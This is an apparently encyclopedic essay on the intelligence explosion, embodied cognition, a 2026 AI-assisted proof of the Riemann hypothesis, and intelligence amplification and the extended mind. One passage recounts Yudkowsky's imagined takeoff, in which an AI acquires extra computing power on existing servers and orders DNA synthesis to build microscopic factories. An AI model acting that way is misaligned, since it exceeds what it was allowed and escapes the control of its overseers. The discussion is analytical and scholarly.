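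Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper but complained that it cleverly avoided defining intelligence, which left readers with no idea what an intelligence explosion would be like. He imagined a society of minds living in a computer simulation that runs faster and faster. If their simulated surroundings speed up as much as they do, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see events that become too fast to follow and eventually look like noise. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group can observe it. An account of one of Chalmers's talks on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies was harsher, and called it "a pretty grave sin" in philosophy to leave AI, AI+ and AI++ undefined.

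In print, Chalmers did define the three terms, though only by comparison with human intelligence. His version with G and H answers most of the complaint, because an outsider could give the simulated minds some open problems and count the solutions. But this version no longer treats intelligence as a single quantity. Anyone who claims that *intelligence* will explode, and not just programming ability and whatever improves with it, still needs a definition of intelligence.

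### Where the system ends

Chalmers allows a system to draw on the world outside it. Selmer Bringsjord had objected that no ordinary computer could create a machine with powers beyond those of a Turing machine. Chalmers replied that this limit applies only if the computer has just its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could observe and manipulate natural processes might use them to assemble such a machine.

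The surroundings enter Chalmers's argument mostly through the condition about defeaters. For Chalmers, a system has a capacity if it will do the thing when it is motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Suppose that AI₅ could design AI₆ only with the help of a new chip factory, and there is no factory. One could say either that AI₅ has the capacity and the missing factory is a defeater, or that AI₅ lacks the capacity. Chalmers recognised in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, gave resource limits as an example, and said that this would not matter much for his purposes.

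The more one includes in "reasonably favourable circumstances", the less one learns from the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, although the argument's logic is unaffected. If every generation needs a factory that the previous one did not, assuming favourable circumstances means assuming that somebody keeps building factories. Chalmers thought that lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than lack of resources, though he noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need.

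The relay team problem also arises here. An AI+ only has to surpass the most intelligent individual, but its creator is likely to be a research community with thousands of members. A system could therefore qualify as AI+ and still be a worse designer than its creator. The version with G avoids this problem if "us" means the whole community, with its computers and libraries. The explosion then begins when a system, or a community of systems, programs better than all of us together, which may be much later.

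### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to be superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and people can improve it by adding members or by organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster. The three make different demands on the four assumptions:

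| Form | One scale of intelligence? | Inside a single mind? | Same in any setting? | Enough to design a better system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No, a clock is enough | Usual picture, but not essential | No, slow surroundings hold it back | Only if a person could do it given more time |
| Collective | Only a rough comparison of results in many fields | No | Only if its organisation moves too | Best where the work divides into parts |
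| Quality | A comparison task by task | Usual picture, but not essential | Left open | Only if its special abilities include design |

The idea of collective superintelligence suggests that not everyone who expects superintelligence imagines one enormous brain. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition, which requires the group to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This standard is very high if humanity as a whole counts as a cognitive system. Hutter was unsure how much this approach could increase intelligence. A bee colony seems more intelligent than a bee, but he saw no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

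The benefit of faster thinking depends on whether the world speeds up too. Hutter pointed out that if only the thinker speeds up, it has longer to consider each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own thinking. Its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. There may be a limit to how much can be learned from a fixed amount of information, however long the thinker reasons about it.

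Chalmers combined speed with numbers. Even if no algorithm could be much cleverer than a human brain, he wrote, a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be as far above us as we are above a dog, if not a mouse. This is fair as a comparison of thinking. But the geniuses also relied on enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and no amount of fast thinking would have produced those in a second.

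### Returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. The question is how much more thinking a system can do if it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky explained the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi let k reach 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.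 The reactor illustrates why the time each round takes can matter as much as the size of the return, though he did not offer it as evidence about minds.

If k for thinking is below 1, a machine's self-improvement soon stalls, perhaps because each further gain requires exponentially more computing power. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, but no single machine contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but he expected k to be far above 1, with short delays between rounds of improvement.

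Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. Over about five million years, our ancestors' brains grew roughly fourfold and became much more capable, and he saw no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took longer than the last. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, and it did not get better at designing brains along the way. He argued that if it could still make steady progress, a designer that becomes more capable with each improvement should make accelerating progress. Farming, science and computers have given people compound growth, but people have never been able to use those gains to redesign their own brains.

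This evidence would be weaker if people surpassed chimpanzees mainly because they can talk, write and accumulate knowledge. The Moon landing would then show what a large population with libraries can do, and little about the returns on a better brain. Learning to accumulate knowledge might also be a gain that a species can make only once. Yudkowsky replied that people may still be far from sharing knowledge fully, since they cannot copy a skill from one head to another, as machines might. He acknowledged that a critic could answer that going from no shared knowledge to a little may be a far bigger gain than going from a little to a lot. He doubted that historical growth figures could settle the question, but found it hard to believe that every big gain of this kind lay in the past.

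The objection only partly weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If people owe their success to communication, machines that communicate better might benefit in the same way, and he deliberately chose the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. But the fossil record would then be weak evidence of how much a single machine could gain by improving its own algorithms.

Yudkowsky also argued that human groups are inefficient. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game against an internet team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that adding thousands of brains did not make up for the difficulty of combining their thoughts. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and he conceded that this weakened the evidence substantially. A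 defender of groups might think it more important that the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as the efficient pursuit of goals across many domains, but he did not want his argument to depend on that definition. He thought that if a machine could build advanced technology, it would not matter whether anyone called it intelligent. He rejected a definition of self-improvement that applied only to an isolated program. One can prove that a program grows in complexity very slowly under that definition, but a real machine would have no reason to remain isolated.

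Yudkowsky's imagined takeoff illustrates this. An AI rewrites its own code and acquires more computing power on existing servers. It then learns to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the results to build microscopic factories. (AlphaFold, a specialised system, has since learned to predict most protein structures without causing a takeoff.) The AI is the story's only protagonist, but it depends on other people's servers, laboratories and published science. In discussing speed, Yudkowsky preferred to imagine a fast human civilisation trapped in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than a fast spirit trapped in a statue.

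The location of intelligence does matter to Yudkowsky's view that one AI project would probably leave all the others behind. This requires that the project's most important gains come from changes to its own algorithms, and that the others be unable to copy them quickly. He contrasted this with a world in which AIs trade improvements freely, so that most of each one's gains come from outside it. Intelligence could still explode in such a world, but not in one part of it alone. Yudkowsky thought a local explosion more likely, mainly because he expected the returns to be so large that even a lead of a few days would be decisive.

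### Better brains

Bostrom also considered routes to superintelligence that begin with people. *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, lists biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised networks of people and machines.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expected parents to begin by choosing among embryos according to their genes, and later to edit the genes. More intelligent children would grow up to develop better methods for their own children. Since each round takes a human generation, he thought the gains would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. By comparison, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers calculated that another 300 years of this trend would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but not AI++. If a generation takes 30 years, embryo selection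 would have to add nine points per generation to match that rate.

Embryo selection relies on a single measure more heavily than Good's or Chalmers's argument does, because a clinic has to rank the embryos. It also assumes that the ranking will hold in the world where the child grows up. A gene that raised test scores mainly by helping children sit still through long lessons, for example, would be less useful to a child whose school had no such lessons. Pearce himself noted that common single-letter differences in DNA explained only a small percentage of the variation in IQ scores. He also drew a warning from an experiment in which Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but seemed to become more sensitive to pain.

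Pearce hoped for faster progress from adults who would edit their own genes later this century and connect their brains to computers. They would use AI to simulate a genetic change before making it, then use their improved brains to build better AI. The improvement happens in a loop of people, software and laboratory equipment, so Pearce need not assume that all the intelligence is in the skull.

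Others doubt that the brain would remain an important part of the loop. Hutter thought that brain-computer interfaces would amplify human intelligence only for a while, because the artificial part would grow until the biological part was unnecessary. Yudkowsky compared the brain to a huge, tangled, undocumented program, which makes it much harder to improve than software. Chalmers expected biological enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion.

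But Chalmers's 2010 paper included another kind of enhancement, which leaves the brain as it is and surrounds it with increasingly sophisticated devices until brain and devices together are far more capable than any brain alone. He called this an "extended mind", a term from the 1998 paper in which he and Andy Clark introduced the thesis, and he stipulated that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind would count as AI+. So one of the best-known defenders of the intelligence explosion is also a founder of the view that thinking can take place partly outside the head. He can hold both views consistently if G measures the programming ability of a person together with her devices. Each generation must then produce a better combination of person and devices, which it might do by improving only the devices.

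## Does intelligence need a body and a world to act in?

Good and Chalmers treated designing a machine as mental work and didn't require the designer to have a body. Supporters of embodied cognition object that thinking depends on having a body that acts in a world, though they disagree about how much. Some say only that acting helps a thinker to learn or saves it effort. Others say that nothing could become intelligent without acting. Enactivists go further and hold that perceiving is itself a skilled activity. For them, seeing that a plate is round means knowing how its outline will narrow as one walks past it. The evidence is best for the mildest claim, but only the stronger ones would give someone who expects superintelligence a reason to doubt it.

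### Robots without a map

Most early mobile robots looked at a room, built an internal model of it, made a plan and then carried it out. This was slow, and if somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried doing without the model. The lowest layer of his first such robot steered away from whatever its sonar detected. A second layer picked a new direction every ten seconds or so, and a third headed for distant places. All the layers ran at once, each connecting sensors to wheels, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since it is always up to date.

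Herbert, a later robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part drove the robot towards anything can-shaped. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke a beam of light between them. No part sent any other a signal that it had found a can, so if a person put a can into Herbert's hand, the arm would draw back with it as if Herbert had found it.

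As with Charniak's car in Boston, the circuits alone do not explain why Herbert ends up with cans. The explanation must also include the facts that the office contains cans, that they stand on desks, and that little else there has their shape.

The robot Herbert could not plan a trip to another building, and critics took Brooks to be saying that a robot should represent nothing. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his reply that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts the aim of studying complete agents in real environments but denies that this requires a robot. It argues that operating systems and databases are also real environments,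 since a program can do things there such as delete a file, and that experiments in them are cheaper.

Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings well, and only a very short time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can get around in the world. If he was right, engineers should expect to build a machine that gets around as well as an insect before they build one that reasons as well as a good mathematician.

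### Looking instead of remembering

People also use the world in place of an internal model, at least when it is in front of them. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen as quickly as they could, using a mouse to fetch blocks from a supply area. Memorising two blocks at a time is well within the limits of visual memory and would have required only four looks at the pattern, but some people looked 18 times. For each block in the pattern, they typically checked its colour, picked up a matching block, looked back to check the position, and put the matching block down.

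| Looks at the pattern for each block | Time per block | What the person had to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Before picking up and again before placing | 3.0 seconds | Almost nothing |
| Only before placing | 2.5 seconds | Colour |
| Only before picking up | 2.0 seconds | Position |
| None | 1.5 seconds | Colour and position |

The slowest method was by far the most common, even though everyone was trying to hurry. Ballard and colleagues concluded that holding things in working memory takes effort and that people avoid it when they can look instead. To test this, they moved the pattern farther away so that looking at it took more effort, and the average fell from 1.3 looks per block to 1.0. When all the blocks were the same colour, so that there was less to find out, the average fell to 0.7, so people were apparently looking for information rather than just glancing about while they waited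 for their hands to catch up.

Ballard and colleagues compared the gaze to a pointer, which stores the address of information in a computer's memory instead of the information itself. Their simulated robot learned to fetch a green block from under another block in seven steps: look at green, look at the top of that stack, pick up, look at an empty bit of table, put down, look at green, pick up. The same steps work wherever the stack is, because the robot acts where it is looking instead of using a list of coordinates.

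They gave a mathematical reason for using few pointers. A learner with M pointers and V ways of looking or moving may have to search roughly (M × V)^s programs of s steps. If V is 10 and s is 5, two pointers give 3.2 million programs and three give 24.3 million.

This is good evidence that people rely on the world in place of some of their memory, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general. A commentary of the same year, *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world* (1997), objects that such experiments neglect meaning, purpose and learning. Pelz, in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, describes the result as a balance between looking and remembering that depends on how much effort each takes. Luo and Franchak (2022) list factors that later researchers have found to shift the balance, including time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. A machine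 with a large, easily accessed memory would balance the two differently. It would still have a growing number of programs to search, but it could keep its pointers aimed at a simulated table, as the robot in the experiment did.

### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein investigated whether an animal has to act in order to learn to see. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a linkage carried the other along so that it moved in the same way and saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested both on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

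A kitten that has spent its days strapped into a carriage might fail the test because it is afraid to move. Hein and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1970 by letting the same kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten passed the test when using the eye it had walked with and failed when using the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues offered a different explanation for it, that kittens with nothing to do stop paying attention. In their experiments, some kittens that could not walk watched toy cars race on a track, while others could set a go-cart moving by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to judge depth.

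Held's experiments on people have a similar history. His volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They adjusted if they walked around, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether somebody else pushed it or they drove it themselves. Several other laboratories found that people could adjust without moving actively, and a few found that people could adjust without moving at all.

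So acting seems to be a very effective way to learn to see, and perhaps the usual way, but these experiments do not show that it is the only way or that the action has to involve legs. The kittens in the go-cart changed what they saw by moving their heads, and a program that steers a simulated camera also changes what it receives.

### Art handed you the pen

Some psychologists have claimed that the body also plays a part in understanding language. They say that a person who hears "Art handed you the pen" simulates receiving a pen, using the parts of the brain that control movement. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported evidence for this. In their experiment, 35 people judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People responded faster when their own movement matched the one in the sentence, an effect of 155 milliseconds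 on an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect and have often cited it to support embodied theories of language.

In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) looked for the effect again in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 participants after exclusions. Glenberg also took part. They announced in advance how they would analyse the data and that they would treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Native English speakers who heard a sentence about movement towards them took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to begin a matching response and 1,929 to begin a mismatching one. For sentences about movement away from them, the averages were 1,942 and 1,941.

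Morey and colleagues warn against concluding too much. They tested one version of one experiment, and other evidence, such as brain scans that show motor areas becoming active when people process language, does not depend on it. Their caution is fair, although a motor area can become active as a side effect of understanding a sentence without contributing to that understanding. Even a large effect would have shown only how people understand sentences about pens, and a system with no hands might understand them in some other way.

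### Heylighen's brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Heylighen used the embodied view to argue against the intelligence explosion in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his commentary on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers had suggested that researchers might develop AI inside a simulated world, where they could study it before it was able to affect the real one. Heylighen replied that such an AI would be like the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives all its signals from a computer. In his view, intelligence grows out of a rich, constant exchange between sensing and acting, and a virtual world is not rich enough to sustain one. He expected a stand-alone AI to remain an expert system, competent in one narrow field.

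He also argued that a process that feeds only on its own results tends to settle down. Anyone with a calculator can watch this happen by entering 100 and pressing the square-root key repeatedly:

100 → 10 → 3.16 → 1.78 → 1.33 → 1.15 → … → 1

Heylighen thought that self-improvement without fresh input would settle in the same way. He did not rule out superhuman intelligence, but he expected it to be a "global brain", a network of people, computers and other technology that organises itself as its members exchange information. The people in the network would keep it connected to the world. This comes close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, so Heylighen disagreed with Chalmers less about whether superhuman intelligence is possible than about what would have it.

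In his reply, Chalmers grouped Heylighen with two other critics, Susan Greenfield and Chris Nunn. Heylighen had said that AI would lack a body, Greenfield that it would lack understanding, and Nunn that it would lack culture. All three suggested that intelligence is more than information processing. Chalmers answered that he had never equated the two, and that his argument would still hold if intelligence meant understanding.

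Chalmers wrote of bodies and culture that "AI can simply build them in." Developers could simulate them, or give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. Heylighen had also suggested that an AI without values would lack something it needed, which would slow any intelligence explosion until it converged. Chalmers observed that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

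This refutes the idea that an AI must lack a body, but it is less convincing on how an AI would get fresh input. A robot learns from the real world only as fast as the world responds. A simulated world can run much faster, but an AI can learn from it only what follows from the rules its makers wrote. Those rules may still have a great many consequences to discover. If a simulation had the rules of chemistry right, for example, an AI could use it to discover drugs that nobody had thought of. But if one of the rules were wrong, the AI could not find that out from the simulation.

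Heylighen's mathematical argument has little to do with bodies. McDermott made the same point without mentioning them, and Chalmers answered him with δ, the minimum gain per generation. The square roots show that some repeated processes converge. Others, such as doubling, do not. And a process can converge at a high level. Take a number, halve it and add 500:

100 → 550 → 775 → 887.5 → … → 1,000

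The gains in this series shrink towards zero and eventually fall below any fixed minimum, but the final value is still ten times the first. Heylighen therefore needs to show that a closed system would stop improving *early*. Chalmers needs gains above some minimum only for the generations it takes to reach superintelligence, but he did not prove that they would last that long.

At least one closed system has improved far beyond human ability. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself on a simulated board. Within hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program, which was already far stronger than any person. Its progress eventually leveled off, as Heylighen would predict. But chess has a complete set of known rules, and a program doesn't need to learn anything about the world beyond the board to play it well.

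### A proof without a body

Mathematics is a harder test of Heylighen's prediction, because it takes much more than applying a short list of rules. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

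Heylighen was wrong about narrowness, because language models of this kind also write software, translate and answer questions about almost anything. The proof contains steps that its human co-author could not have supplied, so it also refutes any version of the embodied view on which a system without a body cannot reason as well as the best human mathematicians.

Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a brain in a vat could do mathematics, because Claude was not isolated from the world. For one thing, it had a human partner, Levent Alpöge, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two worked together for about six weeks. Thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints Alpöge's account, in which he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply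 them, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics. His guidance evidently mattered at the start, but it cannot account for the later steps.

Claude had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Earlier in 2026 it had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it found a lesser result, which Anthropic presented as an extension of ideas that mathematicians had already published. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that an OpenAI model's October proof of a related but weaker statement used many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked quite different to him at first glance.

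If a machine can acquire ideas of number and space by reading, then it does not need a body of its own. A supporter of embodied cognition might reply that people first got these ideas, and so could write about them, by handling things and moving about. That may well be true, but the embodied view then becomes a claim about the history of mathematics.

Feedback is a third source of help, and it bears most directly on the argument about convergence. AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, attempted millions of problems in Lean and learned from the proofs that passed. Developers train models to program in a similar way, by running the models' code and checking whether it works. A proof checker is a little like the office where Herbert collected cans, because it responds to what a system does, regardless of what the system predicted. *Intelligence without Robots* had proposed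 software environments as places for agents to act in long before these systems were built.

Yet Lean provides no information from the outside world. Its verdicts all follow from axioms and definitions that were there from the beginning, so they cannot be the fresh input that Heylighen thought necessary. These systems need Lean to reliably tell good attempts from bad ones. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a system might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding plans are difficult to test because nobody can hold the same wedding thousands of times and keep the arrangements that worked.

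### When the world does the checking

In robotics, whether an attempt succeeds depends on what happens in the physical world. Language models were writing good essays and programs when no robot could be relied on to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, although Brooks's inference from evolution suggests that robotics should have been the easier half of the problem, or at least the half that engineers had to solve first.

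Robots do gain something from text, which apparently helps them choose what to pick up but not learn new movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, described in 2023, was trained on text and pictures from the web and on recordings of robots at work. When asked for an improvised hammer, it could identify a rock as suitable. But its developers reported that it learned no new movements from the web data and could only apply those in its recordings to new objects and requests.

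Simulated practice can teach movement, which supports Chalmers. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich presented Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly almost entirely in simulation, much like a brain in a vat, and then won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. But the researchers also needed a small amount of data from real flights to correct errors in how the simulator modelled the drone's sensors and aerodynamics, and they could not have got those corrections from simulation alone.

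A house is harder to simulate than a race course, since it contains cloth, crumbs, liquids and other people's belongings. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could control robots that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never visited, though they still made mistakes. Most of the training data came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including web pages and different types of robot. Leaving out the web data made the robots worse mainly at handling unfamiliar kinds of object, while leaving out the data from other robots reduced performance much more generally.

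These results are a few years old in a field that moves quickly, so they are a poor guide to what robots will be unable to do. They are more useful for showing what slows learning in the physical world. A proof checker can mark a million attempts without human help, but if a robot drops a jar of honey, someone has to clean the floor before it can try again. For machines to improve at housework as fast as they have improved at mathematics, developers will have to run a great many robots at once or build a simulator accurate enough to model such spills.

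## Can a tool be part of a mind, and what does it then amplify?

A proof checker or a flight simulator improves what a machine can do, but most people would call it equipment and not part of the machine's mind. We can also ask whether a person's tools are part of that person's mind. The engineers who first proposed to amplify human intelligence gave different answers, decades before philosophers took up the question.

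### Sieves, fig trees and bricks

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins by comparing intelligence with physical power. A workman's body supplies about a tenth of a horsepower, and his machinery may supply a thousand. Ashby wrote that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. The figure means little, because IQ scores only compare people with one another, but the proposal behind it was serious. Ashby treated intelligence as selection. Random processes can easily produce correct equations, but mathematicians also reject the wrong ones. A child who doodles for long enough will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1, and Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the same equation, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second.

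One way to amplify selection is to choose the thing that will do the selecting. A gardener who picks a sieve makes one choice, and the sieve then separates thousands of stones from the soil. Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. If he knows of two plumbers and decides to ring Green, he has selected one name from two. His secretary then selects Green's number from the 50,000 in the directory:

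Ashby: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Secretary: log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

Ashby wanted a machine to play the secretary's part in economics. People would state what they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and the machine would try one arrangement after another until it found a stable one that met the conditions. Blind trial and error takes too long for large problems. At a million guesses a second, a machine would need about 390 million years to try every string of 13 symbols with 50 possibilities for each symbol. Ashby knew that the search had to be shortened and discussed ways to do it. His telephone call also raises the question of who should get credit for the extra 14.6 bits, since Ashby did not find the number and the secretary would not have looked for it without him.

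Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, and then saw what he needed to know within seconds. If a computer had done all this preparation instantly, he would have had time for nearly seven times as much real thinking, but he would have been no better at it. Licklider expected a period of partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results. It might last ten years or five hundred, before machines came to dominate thinking altogether.

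The fig tree and the insect remain two organisms, however closely they cooperate. Engelbart, one of the founders of intelligence amplification, used a wider unit in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a person together with the language, artifacts and methods that the person has been trained to use. Even planning a complicated memo is a joint process, because the writer plans with pencil and paper. Engelbart at first disliked the phrase "intelligence amplification" because he didn't hope to make anybody cleverer. He accepted it after concluding that intelligence comes from organisation, in a brain as in a computer, and that tools and methods add further levels of organisation. The person's native intelligence stays the same, and the whole system has the amplified intelligence.

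Engelbart also described a machine, much like a later word processor, that would let a writer copy passages from old drafts by running a stylus over them. He expected it to change how people compose as well as save typing, because a writer who can rearrange text easily can begin with a jumble of ideas and sort them out afterwards.

Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick to see the effect of a worse tool. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to make the letters bigger if they hurried. Engelbart suggested that if our ancestors had had only pencils like this, people would have done fewer calculations, written fewer careful arguments and organised commerce and government differently. This was a hypothesis, and a few lines of clumsy handwriting cannot confirm it. But the brick is a reminder that psychologists who test people with pencil and paper are measuring performance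 with a very good tool.

### The rotate button

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further than Engelbart and argued that some tools are literally part of the user's thinking. One of their examples comes from Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes made of four squares and slides them sideways to fill complete rows.

Clark and Chalmers imagined three people who have to decide whether a shape will fit a gap. One rotates the shape in her head, and another can press a button to rotate it on a screen. The third, who lives in the future, has a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Most people would agree that the implant's work is part of its owner's thinking. Clark and Chalmers asked why the computer's work should be different, when it is the same operation in another place. Replying that thinking has to happen inside the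 skull would assume the point in dispute. They proposed what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that any process we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head is also part of thinking when it happens outside.

People do play Tetris in the second way. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, estimated that a player can turn a shape by 90 degrees on screen in about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button. Turning it mentally takes between 800 and 1,200 milliseconds. The mental figure is rough. It comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, so it probably includes the time they took to recognise the shapes and press a key.

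The players' moves are more persuasive evidence than the timings. Someone who decided where to put a shape before touching it would turn it only as far as necessary. A shape with four possible orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, or 1.5 on average. The players turned shapes more often than this. They sometimes turned a shape before it had fully appeared at the top of the screen, and did so more often when neither the visible part nor its column identified the shape. An early turn revealed the hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, because their main purpose is to make thinking easier or more reliable. A player may make one even though it moves the shape away from its final position.

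*Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (Maglio and Kirsh, 1996) reported that, as one would expect, people undid a larger proportion of their own moves as they learned Tetris. *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray, 2011) disputed this, using recordings of 173 games by 59 tournament entrants, many of them much better players than the earlier volunteers. Among weaker players, extra moves became more common as scores rose, but the best players made almost none. In the game in which the best player scored over a million points, he turned only one of 1,281 shapes further than any placement could require.

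Destefano and colleagues used a version of Tetris in which each shape appears all at once, so they could not test the early turns. Their software also could not reliably distinguish a helpful extra move from a change of mind. But their results suggest that players use the button instead of mental rotation until practice has made their own judgement fast enough. The parity principle could still be true, since it concerns what counts as thinking rather than how often experts need help. However, the results count against the idea that skilled thinkers always rely more on the world.

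### Otto's notebook

A critic could accept that some processing takes place on the screen but still insist that beliefs are in the head. To answer this objection, Clark and Chalmers compared two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

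They then imagined Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" by mistake. This is a harder case for methodological solipsism than Oscar and his double on Twin Earth, because Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets. Oscar and his double behave alike, so a psychologist explaining their movements can ignore the difference between their liquids.

A solipsist can reply that each man believes only that the address is in his notebook, reads it, and then forms a belief about the museum. On this account, their behaviour starts to differ when different marks reach their eyes. Clark and Chalmers considered this explanation needlessly complicated, like explaining Inga's walk by her belief that the address was in her memory. They seem to be right about an ordinary day. But if rain has smudged the ink, a psychologist will want to mention that Otto has to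 read the notebook, just as she would want to mention Inga's memory if Inga were drunk.

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some of the information people can look up counts as part of what they believe. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can get at the information easily and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this condition was necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail such tests. A chatbot fails at least the test of automatic acceptance for any user who checks its answers first.

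Clark and Chalmers also considered the objection that real thinking must be portable. On this "Naked Mind" view, a person's mind is the package of abilities she can use anywhere, and everything else is an optional extra. This is close to individualism about ability. Clark and Chalmers agreed that such a package is worth studying. But they thought portability mattered only because it makes a resource reliable, and an engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt can rely on that too. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk. They wrote that taking away the external part of such a system lowers competence just as removing part of the brain would.

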